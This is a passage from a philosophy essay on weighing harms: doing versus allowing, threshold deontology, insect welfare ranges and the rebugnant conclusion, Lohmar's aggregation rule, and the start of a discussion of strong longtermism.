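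If the 0.08 improvement from Oregon's tooth caps were the whole burden of a bad tooth, the Dutch rule would exclude the caps, however cheap they were. The rule uses a fixed cut-off, so it is closer to Liao and Lim's threshold than to Voorhoeve's comparison of claims. It excludes a burden of 0.09 and admits one of 0.11, even though the two are close enough in severity that, on Voorhoeve's rule, the choice between them should depend on the number of patients.

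## Inflicting harm and failing to prevent it

So far, the bystander has only had to decide whom to help. Suppose he concludes that a billion headaches are worse than an hour of agony. It doesn't follow that he may cause the agony himself to prevent them. Three versions of the case differ only in how one person comes to suffer:

| Version | How the bystander can prevent the headaches | His part in the agony |
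|---|---|---|
| Rescue | He sends out painkillers instead of helping someone with a painful illness | He fails to prevent it |
| Diversion | Fumes are about to give everyone a headache, and he turns a valve that sends them all into one person's room | He causes it as a side effect |
| Serum | He tortures a healthy woman for an hour, because her blood will then contain the only cure | He causes it as a means to the cure |

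In each version, either one person ends up in agony or a billion people have headaches. If only outcomes matter, the right choice is the same in all three. But many people who would let him send out the painkillers would be horrified if he tortured someone for the serum.

### Trolleys and transplants

The standard cases about causing harm involve deaths. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed and which is heading for five workmen. He can turn onto a side track, but he will then kill one man there. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) compares the driver with a surgeon whose five patients will die without new organs. A healthy young man's organs would save them, but he refuses to give them up. Everyone Thomson asked thought that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not cut up the young man, although each would kill one person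 and save five.

Foot's explanation was that killing is much worse than letting die. The surgeon would be killing one person to avoid letting five die. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. To test this, Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. The bystander kills nobody if he does nothing, so Foot's explanation implies that he should leave the switch alone. Yet it seems permissible for him to turn the trolley too.

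Thomson proposed that the bystander may act because he moves an existing threat from five people to one, and because sending a trolley down another track doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights. The surgeon would create a new threat, since organ failure endangers his patients but a knife would kill the young man. Pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley would redirect an existing threat, but the push itself would violate his rights even if the trolley missed him.

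Judith Jarvis Thomson admitted that she didn't see why diverting a threat should be a special case, and in 2008 she reversed her view that a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. Few people would turn the trolley onto themselves if they could, and she argued that someone who wouldn't make that sacrifice may not impose it on a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Fitzpatrick's reply that morality can't demand such an extreme sacrifice of the bystander, but that he still has a compelling reason to reduce the number of deaths.

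Even if the bystander may turn the trolley, it isn't clear that he may divert the fumes. Everyone on the tracks faces death, so turning the trolley means fewer people suffer the same harm. Diverting the fumes replaces many mild headaches with one person's agony. This is an improvement on the additive rule if there are enough headaches, but on limited aggregation the one person's claim is stronger however many there are. A general permission to divert threats therefore can't settle the case without a rule for combining harms.

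Thomson also imagines that the surgeon poisoned his five patients himself to inherit their money, and now regrets it. If he spares the young man, he will have murdered five people instead of killing one, which is a worse thing to have done. But it would still be wrong for him to operate. So even when we know which of two acts is worse, we may not know which one is permissible.

### Harming someone as a means

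The doctrine of double effect separates the cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), it sometimes permits us to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when we may not cause the same harm as a means to that good. One test is whether the plan would still work if the victim vanished just beforehand. The bystander could still save the five workmen if the side track were empty, and could still divert the fumes into an empty room. But the surgeon needs the young man's organs, and the serum has to come from the tortured woman.

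This test gives a doubtful answer if the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would hit the five unless the one man's body stopped it. The bystander then needs the man to be there. Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. People who accept a strict ban on using others disagree.

In Foot's hospital case, doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release deadly fumes into the room of another patient, whom they can't move. They wouldn't be using him to save the five, yet making the gas still seems wrong. So a serious harm doesn't become acceptable just because it is a side effect.

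### The consequentialist's objections

Consequentialists deny that either distinction matters in itself. The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

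Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less justification than other people to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. Similarly, it may take more to justify killing than letting die, even if Smith and Jones are equally wicked.

Another objection is that the line between doing and allowing is unclear. Suppose a man's accountant is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village, and the man phones to stop the donation. He seems only to let the villagers die. But someone who pulls away a safety net while a person is falling towards it seems to kill that person, although both act to remove something that would have saved a life. Jeff McMahan thinks the difference depends partly on who provided the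 help and whether it was already working. That fits these two cases, but philosophers still disagree about many others.

Consequentialists also find it odd to forbid an act that would prevent more acts of the same kind. Rawling's *Deontology* explains their view that if intentional killing is bad, we should minimise it, even by killing someone ourselves. Deontologists, who think some acts can be wrong even when they have the best outcome, usually answer that each person's duty is to refrain from torture themselves, not to minimise the total amount of it. This is consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that many people find it narcissistic to avoid doing wrong oneself while the world gets worse.

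Our intuitions about harm may also depend on wording. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent of another group chose it when they described it as certain to let 400 die. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because we see killing as a loss and letting die as a missed gain.

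Frances Kamm tests this by imagining a driver who is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches town. He will be too late unless he runs over a healthy person blocking the road. All six people stand to lose a life they would otherwise have kept, but running the person over still seems wrong.

I think Quinn gives the best positive argument for the distinction. If other people may injure someone whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, then his body belongs to the community rather than to him, and the community can use it however does the most good. In the serum version, if harms add and agony is 6,000 times as bad as a headache, the woman's refusal would make no difference once there were more than 6,000 headaches. The person with the painful illness is in a different position, because the bystander takes nothing from her by helping others.

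Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn shows only that some rights must take priority, not why rights against harm should. Fiona Woollard answers that our bodies and belongings are ours only if other people may not intrude on them and we don't always have to put them at others' service. This explains why we may sometimes allow harm that we may not cause, but it doesn't show how strong the right against harm should be.

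### How much has to be at stake

Absolutists think that no amount of good can justify torturing an innocent person. Threshold deontologists think torture can be justified when enough is at stake, so it might be wrong to torture someone to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand. A simple version of this view sets the same threshold for every forbidden act, while a sliding-scale version sets a higher threshold for more serious wrongs.

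In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) gives a good reason to prefer a sliding scale. She thinks we may kick someone in the shin to save four lives if it causes only brief pain and a bruise, but that the surgeon may not kill the young man for the same net gain. The worse an act is for the victim, the more good it has to do for others to be permissible. She leaves open whether any amount of good could justify killing him.

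Suppose the bystander may torture the woman only if doing so prevents at least a thousand times as much harm as it causes. If every harm counts, he may torture her to prevent six million headaches. Like a prioritarian weight, the threshold protects her only until the number of headaches is large enough. Norcross would permit killing to prevent enough headaches, and he doesn't require even this much protection.

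Thomson thinks it would be wrong to kick someone to give tiny satisfactions to a great many people, even if the total benefit were large. A supporter of limited aggregation could say that preventing headaches helps to justify the kick, which might be about as bad as a headache, but doesn't help to justify torture. On this view, only preventing harms such as death, paralysis or the torture of other people could help to justify torture.

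This restriction seems right if a threshold is meant to allow for catastrophes. A thousand deaths are a catastrophe for a thousand people, while a billion headaches aren't a catastrophe for anyone. But if someone also thinks that enough headaches would be worse than a thousand deaths, the restriction awkwardly commits him to saying that we may torture a person to prevent the less bad outcome but not the worse one.

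Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions that rescue a theory from its counterexamples. It is hard to see why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. Alexander also thinks a threshold can have perverse results. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, a bystander could pull another person into danger and so make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save the rest.

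A deontologist can reply that if a right has finite strength, it already has a threshold, because enough good must outweigh it. We can know this without knowing exactly how much is enough. Thomson doesn't expect a theory of rights to provide a precise formula, because the answer also depends on other people's claims and on whether there is another way to do the same good. Prioritarians can't prove that their weight should be 10 rather than 11 either. We can also refuse to count a danger that Alexander's bystander created in order to reach the threshold. These replies seem good enough to defend having a threshold, but they don't help someone whose case falls close to it.

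### Risks that everyone runs

A new road will almost certainly lead to someone's injury, although nobody can say whose. A ban on causing harm, however improbable, would forbid building it. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the distinction between doing and allowing could lead to paralysis, because almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. So anyone who accepts the distinction has to explain why it is permissible to impose some risks.

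Norcross used speed limits to argue that we already accept deaths for convenience, but the victims' complaint depends on who runs the risk and who benefits. Suppose a road spares each of a million residents one headache's worth of inconvenience a year, and each year a crash puts one person through an hour of agony. If all the residents run the same risk, that risk is only about as bad for each of them as 0.006 of a headache, so the road is worth the risk for everyone.

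Now suppose the whole risk falls on a hundred people who live beside the road and never use it. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of agony, which is as bad as 60 headaches, and gains nothing. The total harm and benefit are unchanged, but the residents have a much stronger complaint, because the planners can't defend the road as a good bet for them.

Consent would answer the complaint, but people rarely give it. Thomson considers the suggestion that workmen accept the risk of a runaway trolley when they take the job. She points out that nobody asks them to, that they probably never think about it, and that turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if everyone on the tracks were a child. Residents don't consent to a crash by living near a road either, so the planners have to show that the risk is fair.

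Thomson holds that someone who is about to infringe a person's claim must first seek her permission, and must compensate her afterwards if he couldn't get it in time. If the woman in the serum version volunteers, the bystander can prevent the headaches without violating her rights. If she refuses, he can't act as though he had been unable to ask her.

Compensation can make an imposed risk fairer. If drivers pay a toll into a fund for crash victims, the people who gain from the road share some of the loss. Thomson adds that when two people's claims conflict, it may be right to infringe the stronger claim if we can compensate only the person who holds it. But money can't fully make up for agony, and it is no use to the dead. Paying a woman afterwards also wouldn't excuse the bystander for torturing her when she had said no.

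### From a ranking to a verdict

After deciding which outcome is worse, someone judging an act still has to ask:

1. Would the victim suffer the same harm if the agent did nothing? If so, the choice is about whom to help.
2. If not, does the agent divert an existing threat or create a new one? Creating one is harder to justify.
3. Would the plan still work if the victim weren't there? If not, the agent is using her.
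4. Can the agent get her permission, or prevent the other harms in a way that violates nobody's rights?
5. Is each harm he would prevent serious enough to count against hers, and is the total large enough to justify causing it?
6. If he is imposing a risk, do the people who run it also benefit, and who will compensate those who lose?

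## Weighing insects against humans

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects alive today at about 10^19 and suppose that each has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences. Together, insects would then have the capacity of 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the human population. They add the premise, commonly accepted by classical utilitarians and others, that the concern we owe a being is proportional to this capacity. If that is right, the welfare of insects might be our highest ethical priority.

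A weight of one millionth is modest. Of the formulas compared earlier, the least favorable to insects makes welfare range proportional to neuron count, and even that gives a black soldier fly about four millionths of a human's range. Many insects are smaller than this fly, but Rethink Priorities' median estimate for the fly is 0.013, which is 13,000 times one millionth.

This table divides the insects' expected total by the total for eight billion humans:

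| An insect's range if it is sentient | Certainly sentient | 10 per cent likely | 1 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a human's | 1,250,000 | 125,000 | 12,500 |
| A millionth | 1,250 | 125 | 12.5 |
| A billionth | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |

When each insect counts for a millionth as much as a human, humans have the larger total only if the probability that insects are sentient is below 1 in 1,250. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give an example that falls in the middle of the table. They describe a citizens' panel that gives each species seats according to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience. Insects would have about a hundred times as many seats as humans.

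These averages don't show whether the risks are independent. If a million people each run a separate 10 per cent risk of a headache, very close to 100,000 of them will get one. A 10 per cent chance that ants are sentient is different, because all ants have much the same kind of brain. Either all of them are sentient or none are, so helping a billion ants is no more likely to do any good than helping a thousand. Bees could be sentient even if silkworms are not, so spreading help across several kinds of insect reduces the risk of wasting it all. But evidence about one kind is also evidence about the others, so the risk never averages out as it does with the headaches.

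People who dislike risk could draw opposite conclusions from this. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* examines three forms of risk aversion as alternatives to maximising expected value. According to Rethink Priorities, one form strengthens the case for helping numerous animals that may not be sentient, while the other two favour humans and other large animals. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome, in which all the insects suffer and nobody helps, has a reason to help them, but someone more concerned to avoid achieving nothing has a reason to help people.

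### Ten million ants or a neighbour

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a human, the colony counts for ten humans. If ants are also only 10 per cent likely to be sentient, the colony's expected weight falls to one human, the same as the neighbour's.

That comparison leaves out how much longer each would have lived, which matters a great deal when the harm is death. Suppose the neighbour would live another forty years and each ant another year. Even if ants are certainly sentient, the colony would lose the equivalent of ten human years, compared with the neighbour's forty. The colony would need more than forty million ants for its loss to exceed his. If the trolley instead caused the neighbour and each ant an hour of agony, equally bad relative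 to their own ranges, the ants' agony would count ten times as much in total as his. So the weight that makes the world's insects outweigh humanity can still favour saving the neighbour's life over the colony.

Sebo's 2025 book, *The Moral Circle*, takes seriously the possibility that all beings who matter morally have an equal stake in life, so that the best possible ant life matters as much as the best possible elephant life. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that, if the value of lives also adds up, we should steer the trolley towards a human stranger to save two ants. Few people will accept this. The insect arithmetic gives each ant only a millionth of a human's weight, so it doesn't require that conclusion.

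Erring on the side of caution could mean refusing to kill ten million beings that may be sentient, or refusing to kill a neighbour who certainly is, so the principle doesn't settle which to choose. Caution also adds nothing to expected-value reasoning unless it sometimes recommends a different act. In Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a cautious person pays 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, even though the expected loss is only 5.

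### The rebugnant conclusion

The cases so far involve insects that already exist, but Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, asks which beings we should create. He starts with a problem from Parfit. One population has a million people with a million units of pleasure each, and another has two million people with 999,999 units each. The second seems better. But if we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end up with an enormous population that has far more total pleasure but only one unit per person. Parfit called the claim that this last population is the best the "repugnant conclusion".

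Sebo replaces the people at the end of the series with ants. Classical utilitarianism implies that, all else equal, we should bring about a population of ants rather than a population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion".

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, assigns numbers to a case from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a character has bred insects that spend their few hours of adult life in bliss. Suppose there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that these "yayflies" feel anything, and that, if they do, each has a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime. Suppose too that the resources that keep one person alive for a day could produce a hundred million yayflies. The resources for a human life of 100,000 days would then produce 10^13 yayflies, with an expected total of 10,000 human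 lifetimes of pleasure. (Schwitzgebel's post gives a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand.) Producing yayflies would yield more expected pleasure than sustaining the person unless the chance that yayflies are sentient were below one in ten million.

Sebo sees two possible responses. One is to accept the conclusion. He expects it to seem wrong to us even if it is right, because we are biased towards our own interests, our own species and the status quo, and because we respond poorly to large numbers. The other is to reject part of classical utilitarianism. We could deny that pleasure is the only good, and perhaps then that we can compare a human's wellbeing with an ant's. We could also deny that a world with more total pleasure is always better, or that we must always bring about the best world. Sebo thinks accepting the conclusion is better than rejecting any of these claims.

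Sebo doubts, however, that we will face the choice in its pure form any time soon. We know much more about how to give humans good lives than about how to do so for insects. Nobody will be able to help other animals in the distant future unless humanity survives, so neglecting people now could also reduce welfare in the long run. He finds both points plausible but not decisive, since people could learn how to help insects and could one day be secure enough to devote more resources to other beings. He also extends the argument to artificial minds and to microbes, which are far more numerous than insects and far less likely to be sentient.

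The rebugnant conclusion is easier to avoid than the arithmetic about existing insects. Someone who sees no moral reason to create happy beings will see none to breed yayflies, but she must still decide how much it matters if existing insects are in pain.

### What a single act can change

A total of 10^13 human equivalents would settle a choice only if the choice affected every insect. Suppose a donor can spare either one person an hour of agony or some number of insects an hour of suffering that is as bad relative to an insect's welfare range as agony is relative to a human's. If insects are certainly sentient and each has a millionth of a person's weight, she should help the insects if there are more than a million of them. If the probability that they are sentient is 10 per cent, there must be more than ten million. Her choice therefore depends on how many insects her money can reach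 and whether she knows how to help them. Farmed insects are the most likely candidates because people control how they live and die.

It isn't clear whether wild insects' lives are good or bad. Many small animals produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early. Sebo notes that this makes it more likely that their lives contain more suffering than pleasure overall. But nobody knows how much a larva feels when it dies, or how that compares with any pleasure an adult feels. If most insect lives are bad, a large insect population is regrettable, and creating more insects would make things worse.

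Climate change may produce a world with more small animals and fewer large ones. If it does, and the small animals have more expected welfare than the large ones, classical utilitarianism implies that climate change is good or bad in that period mainly because of its effects on the small animals. Sebo adds that it could still be bad in the long run by making humanity less likely to survive.

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* argues that inaction is hard to justify even if wild animals' total welfare is positive, because it is almost certainly lower than it could be. This is a good reason to study wild animals, but it doesn't establish what anyone should do for them now.

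### Do worms in the soil outweigh everything else?

Vasco Grilo, whose neuron formula appeared earlier, argues that if we extend Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges to soil animals, then in most decisions about helping people or farmed animals, the effects on soil animals outweigh the effects on the people or farmed animals. Soil contains vast numbers of mites, springtails and nematodes, which are tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. Almost anything that changes how much food people grow also changes how many of these animals live in the soil.

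Grilo estimates that campaigns to free hens from cages affect soil animals about 28 times as much as they affect the hens. He estimates that the charities GiveWell recommends for helping people in low-income countries affect soil animals about 88,000 times as much as they affect people. The people these charities save need food, so farmers cultivate more land, and Grilo expects cropland to contain fewer soil animals than the land it replaces. His best guess is that soil animals have bad lives, so he counts the reduction as a further benefit of saving people.

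Grilo puts the probability that nematodes have bad lives at only 58.7 per cent, so a small change in that judgement would turn the supposed benefit into a harm of the same enormous size. He replies that being unsure whether an effect is good or bad doesn't make its expected value zero. For example, if a policy certainly helps farmed animals by 1 unit, but has a 30 per cent chance of harming nematodes by 1,000 units and a 20 per cent chance of helping them by 1,000, it does 99 units of net harm on average.

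Fischer, who led the Moral Weight Project, answered that his team built its models for animals for which there is good evidence of sentience. He supports using them, with trepidation, only for animals that pass some threshold of plausibility. He added that a person can use the welfare ranges without maximising expected value, and can reasonably believe that progress for the smallest animals has to begin with victories for larger ones. Grilo noted that a Rethink Priorities model had put the probability of sentience at 6.8 per cent for nematodes, barely below the 8.2 per cent for silkworms, which the project did cover. Duffy replied that the true figure for nematodes is much closer to zero. She said the project included young insects such as silkworms to see what the models would imply, not because Fischer thought the models applied to them.

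This reply leaves the cut-off unexplained. If the models are unreliable for silkworms, their published silkworm estimates deserve little trust, and it is hard to say why the estimates for slightly more complex insects deserve much more. Lowering the nematodes' weight may not help either. Fischer calculated that a 0.5 per cent chance of sentience could give a nematode a weight of about 0.00027. Grilo's estimate was already about 42 times lower, and the soil animals still dominated the results.

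The ecological assumptions behind the estimates are weaker than the multiplication. The estimates assume that crops replace grassland, but in some places crops replace forest. Different kinds of nematode may also respond to farming in opposite ways. Joey Savoie, who runs AIM, said that estimates this fragile aren't enough to change his mind. Grilo thinks that even a fragile estimate should influence someone whose previous view was also little more than a guess. But he too thinks research on soil animals should take priority over changing how people use land, and the estimates seem too weak to justify more than that.

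### Can an insect's benefit be too small to count?

*The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar 2025) rejects the argument from limited aggregation that, if a headache is too small to count against a death, anything that happens to an insect may be too small as well. Lohmar defines a low-welfare species as one whose welfare range is at least several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. He measures the range over a whole lifetime, so a short life makes it smaller. If a fly's momentary range is 0.013 times a human's and it lives for six weeks, its lifetime range is about a fifty-thousandth of that of a human who lives to 80.

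The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can benefit an animal by more than its welfare range.
2. A low-welfare species' range is tiny compared with a human's, so its largest benefits are tiny compared with the largest human benefits, such as having one's life saved.
3. No number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to another individual compared with which each of them is tiny.
4. So no number of benefits to a low-welfare species can outweigh saving a human life.

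Lohmar rejects the third premise, although it explains why headaches can't outweigh a life. He asks us to imagine a species whose welfare range is so large that it makes ours tiny, perhaps because its members live far longer or feel far more intensely. The idea resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gains more welfare from each resource than all of us would together. Nozick used it to argue against utilitarianism, which seems to require us to give the monster everything.

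The utility monster gains more than everyone else combined, so someone could think its larger gain is the only reason to give it priority. Lohmar therefore changes the numbers. The same resources can either give one member of the high-welfare species a benefit a million times as large as the largest possible human benefit, or give a billion humans that largest benefit. The humans would gain a thousand times as much in total. But each human's gain is tiny compared with the other being's, so the third premise still requires us to help that one being. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong.

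The example has the same structure as the insect case. If an insect's welfare range is a millionth of ours, a billion insects compare to one human as the billion humans compare to the high-welfare being. Anyone who would help the humans but not the insects needs to explain the difference. One could say that major human benefits are large in themselves, while no benefit to an insect is. Lohmar calls this response "suspiciously convenient", because a high-welfare being would presumably draw the line above our largest benefits. Another response is that some human goods are worth more than any amount of the goods an insect can have. But a high-welfare species might have goods that outrank ours in the same way, and few of us would then give that species absolute priority.

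Someone who adds up every benefit can agree with Lohmar about the billion humans and still reject his view that headaches never outweigh a life. His counterexample therefore refutes one way of denying that harms to enough insects could outweigh harms to humans, but it doesn't show that any limit on adding harms is correct.

### The arguments from fairness and empathy

Lohmar gives two further arguments for letting insects count, the first of which is about fairness. We can almost always use money to save human lives. If a human life outweighed any number of benefits to insects, we should never spend money on insects, however effectively it would help them. We arguably shouldn't even spend a minute helping a bee out of a room, since enough spare minutes could add up to something important for a person. Lohmar thinks treating insects this way would be extreme discrimination. He compares it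 to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare, which would obviously be unfair.

People with headaches have no similar complaint when a rescuer saves a life instead of treating them. An important difference seems to be that each of them has other interests, such as staying alive, that would count on another occasion. If we dismiss an insect's greatest benefit as too small, we dismiss everything that could ever happen to it, because it never has anything larger at stake.

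The argument from empathy starts from the animal's point of view. A bee's greatest joy may be much weaker or shorter than ours, but it is the best that the bee can have, and its life is all it has. Lohmar accepts that a bee may be unable to think about its life in this way. He asks instead how it would be appropriate for an individual with a bee's capacity for welfare to see things, and concludes that some of what is good for the bee is significant from that perspective.

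This argument is less persuasive than the one about fairness. Suppose the worst thing a creature can feel is a faint itch. The itch would be the worst moment of its life, but it would still feel no worse than a faint itch. Taking the creature's perspective seriously should include recognizing how little it feels.

### Lohmar's rule

Lohmar proposes that a benefit is relevant if either its absolute size or its relative size is large enough compared with that of the competing benefit. Relative size is the benefit's size as a share of the individual's welfare range or of its actual welfare, and he leaves open which. He rejects using the species' welfare range, because a person whose illness greatly restricts how well her life can go should not have her benefits dismissed on the grounds that they would be small for a typical human.

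He needs both tests because the relative test gives absurd results when used alone. Suppose curing a headache is as large a benefit, in absolute terms, as saving a bee's life. The headache is trivial relative to what a human can have, while the bee's life is most of what a bee can have. Under the relative test alone, we would have to save one bee rather than spare everyone on Earth a headache.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a human's lifetime welfare range is a million units, a bee's is 2, and a high-welfare being's is a trillion. Saving a life is worth half the range for that species, and curing a human's headache is worth 1 unit. A benefit is relevant if it is at least a tenth as large as the competing benefit on either test.

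| Many could receive | One could receive | Absolute sizes | Relative sizes | Can the many outweigh the one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache cures | A human life | 1 and 500,000 | 0.000001 and 0.5 | No |
| Headache cures | A bee's life | 1 and 1 | 0.000001 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Human lives | A high-welfare life | 500,000 and 500 billion | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Bee lives | A human life | 1 and 500,000 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

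Lohmar wants these verdicts in his four cases, but they form a circle if we add up relevant benefits by their absolute size. Then 500,001 bees outweigh one human life, 500,002 headaches outweigh those bees, and the human life outweighs any number of headaches. Limited aggregation already produced circles like this among humans, but those involved harms of different sizes. Here a bee's life and a headache are exactly the same size, yet only the bees can outweigh the person.

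The problem is worse for hypothetical creatures whose whole range of feeling is narrower than the discomfort of a dust speck in a human eye. Under Lohmar's rule, enough of their agonies can outweigh a person's agony, because each is severe relative to the creature's range, but no number of dust specks can, although each speck feels worse than any of those agonies. Lohmar could exclude creatures whose range falls below some minimum, but he rejected a similar threshold as anthropocentric when it protected humans.

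The rule also needs a way to handle doubtful sentience. Suppose we multiply a benefit by the probability that the animal is sentient before testing its relative size. With a cut-off of a tenth, silkworms, which have an 8 per cent probability of sentience, are excluded, while black soldier flies, at 29 per cent, are included. Most soil animals would presumably be excluded too. If we test the benefit first and multiply afterwards, all of these animals are included. Multiplying first would answer Grilo's argument, but a small change to a very rough estimate could then determine whether trillions of animals count.

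In the headache case, the rule makes a large difference to insects in agony and none to insects with mild pains. Suppose one person faces an hour of agony, and many animals face an hour that is equally bad relative to their own ranges. Using the 2023 median estimates, and the same cut-off of a tenth, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chickens needed to outweigh the person | Black soldier flies needed |
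|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 4 | 77 |
| Limited aggregation by absolute size | 4 | No number is enough |
| Lohmar's rule | 4 | 77 |

Suppose instead that each animal's pain is only as bad for it as a ten-minute headache is for a human, and that an hour of human agony is as bad as 6,000 such human headaches. Under full aggregation, the earlier figure of about 460,000 flies is enough to match the person's agony. Under either limited view, no number of flies is enough. If flies' worst pain is much milder than ours, a lexical threshold set at the level of human agony would exclude them in both cases.

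### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that common moral principles, together with what scientists now say about animals, threaten the priority we give to humans. One of them is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to explain why we should give so little weight to our strong sense that it is wrong. Bias is a reasonable explanation, since humans benefit from believing that humans come first. But someone could use the same explanation to defend almost any attack on human interests, so it can't replace an argument for adding up welfare across species. Anyone who accepts the conclusion also has to accept its practical consequences. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why it would be disproportionate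 to raze London to prevent the insect and other animal deaths that occur there every year. Sebo could answer that we don't know enough about insects, and that people must look after themselves to be able to help others. Both answers could stop being true, and he accepts that humans might one day have to live mainly to serve other beings.

His practical advice is much milder. He recommends looking for policies that help both humans and animals, and making some sacrifices for animals while still meeting our own needs. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this not entirely frank, because if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, it is unclear why we should take meeting our own needs for granted.

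Those who reject the conclusion can deny any of several premises, but each denial raises a difficulty. Denying that insects feel enough to matter requires very low estimates. If an insect has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and a millionth of a human's weight, insects together still count for over twelve times as much as humanity, and Rethink Priorities found no good argument for going below 1 per cent for any invertebrate it studied. Those who give humans a higher moral status must explain why the highest status begins with us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that if sophisticated minds deserve priority, we may lose ours to artificial minds that are at least as sophisticated. Those who deny that small benefits add up must answer Lohmar's case of the billion humans.

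The premise that we must always maximise welfare seems the easiest to give up. Sebo allows that relationships, past wrongs and a greater ability to help can justify favouring those close to us. A person can then save her neighbour from the trolley without claiming that ten million ants are worth less. But she has to say how much favouritism is allowed, because permission to ignore insects entirely would be hard to distinguish from the prejudice Lohmar describes. Limited permission would still leave her with duties to insects. For example, if an insect farmer could kill a million larvae more quickly at almost no cost, loyalty to other humans would not excuse refusing.

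## Weighing future people against people alive now

People born in a thousand years will presumably feel pain much as we do, so they don't raise the doubts about sentience and welfare ranges that insects do. But we don't know how many of them there will be, or whether anything we do now can help them.

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. This view relies on the moral premise that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state directly in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. It also relies on two factual premises, that the expected number of future people is vast and that we can improve their prospects.

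Greaves and MacAskill's most conservative estimate is 100 trillion future people. Humanity would reach that number if it lasted a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion people living in each century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gets the same figure from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives for another billion years. According to Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), about 100 billion people have ever lived, so there would be a thousand future people for each person born so far.

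Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is far higher, at 10^24, because they give some weight to the possibility that people settle other planets or create conscious digital minds. The estimate is an average weighted by probability, so very large populations can dominate it even when they are unlikely. A 50 per cent chance of early extinction halves the expected number of future people, but a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way with 10^36 people adds 10^32 to it.

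The estimates also depend on how long humanity stays in danger. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent per century, humanity could expect to last about another hundred centuries, and the expected number of future people would be about a trillion. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a habitable Earth doesn't guarantee a large expected population, though Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds a reply by Chappell persuasive.

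This table shows how many lives Greaves and MacAskill think $100 would save or add on average, depending on the expected number of future people. For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives in the near future.

| Use of $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^24 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
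| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the conservative estimate, only AI safety does better than bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 per cent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives. They think it would be unreasonable to believe figures that low, but admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence. Their figures also date from 2021 and depend on the world spending very little on the problem.

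### Small sure benefits and tiny chances of large ones

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) distinguishes two trade-offs that longtermists might ask us to make. In the first, Lisa can spend a million dollars on saving one person's life now or on setting up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. In the second, Sarah can give a million dollars to about a thousand very poor households or to AI research that has a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people.

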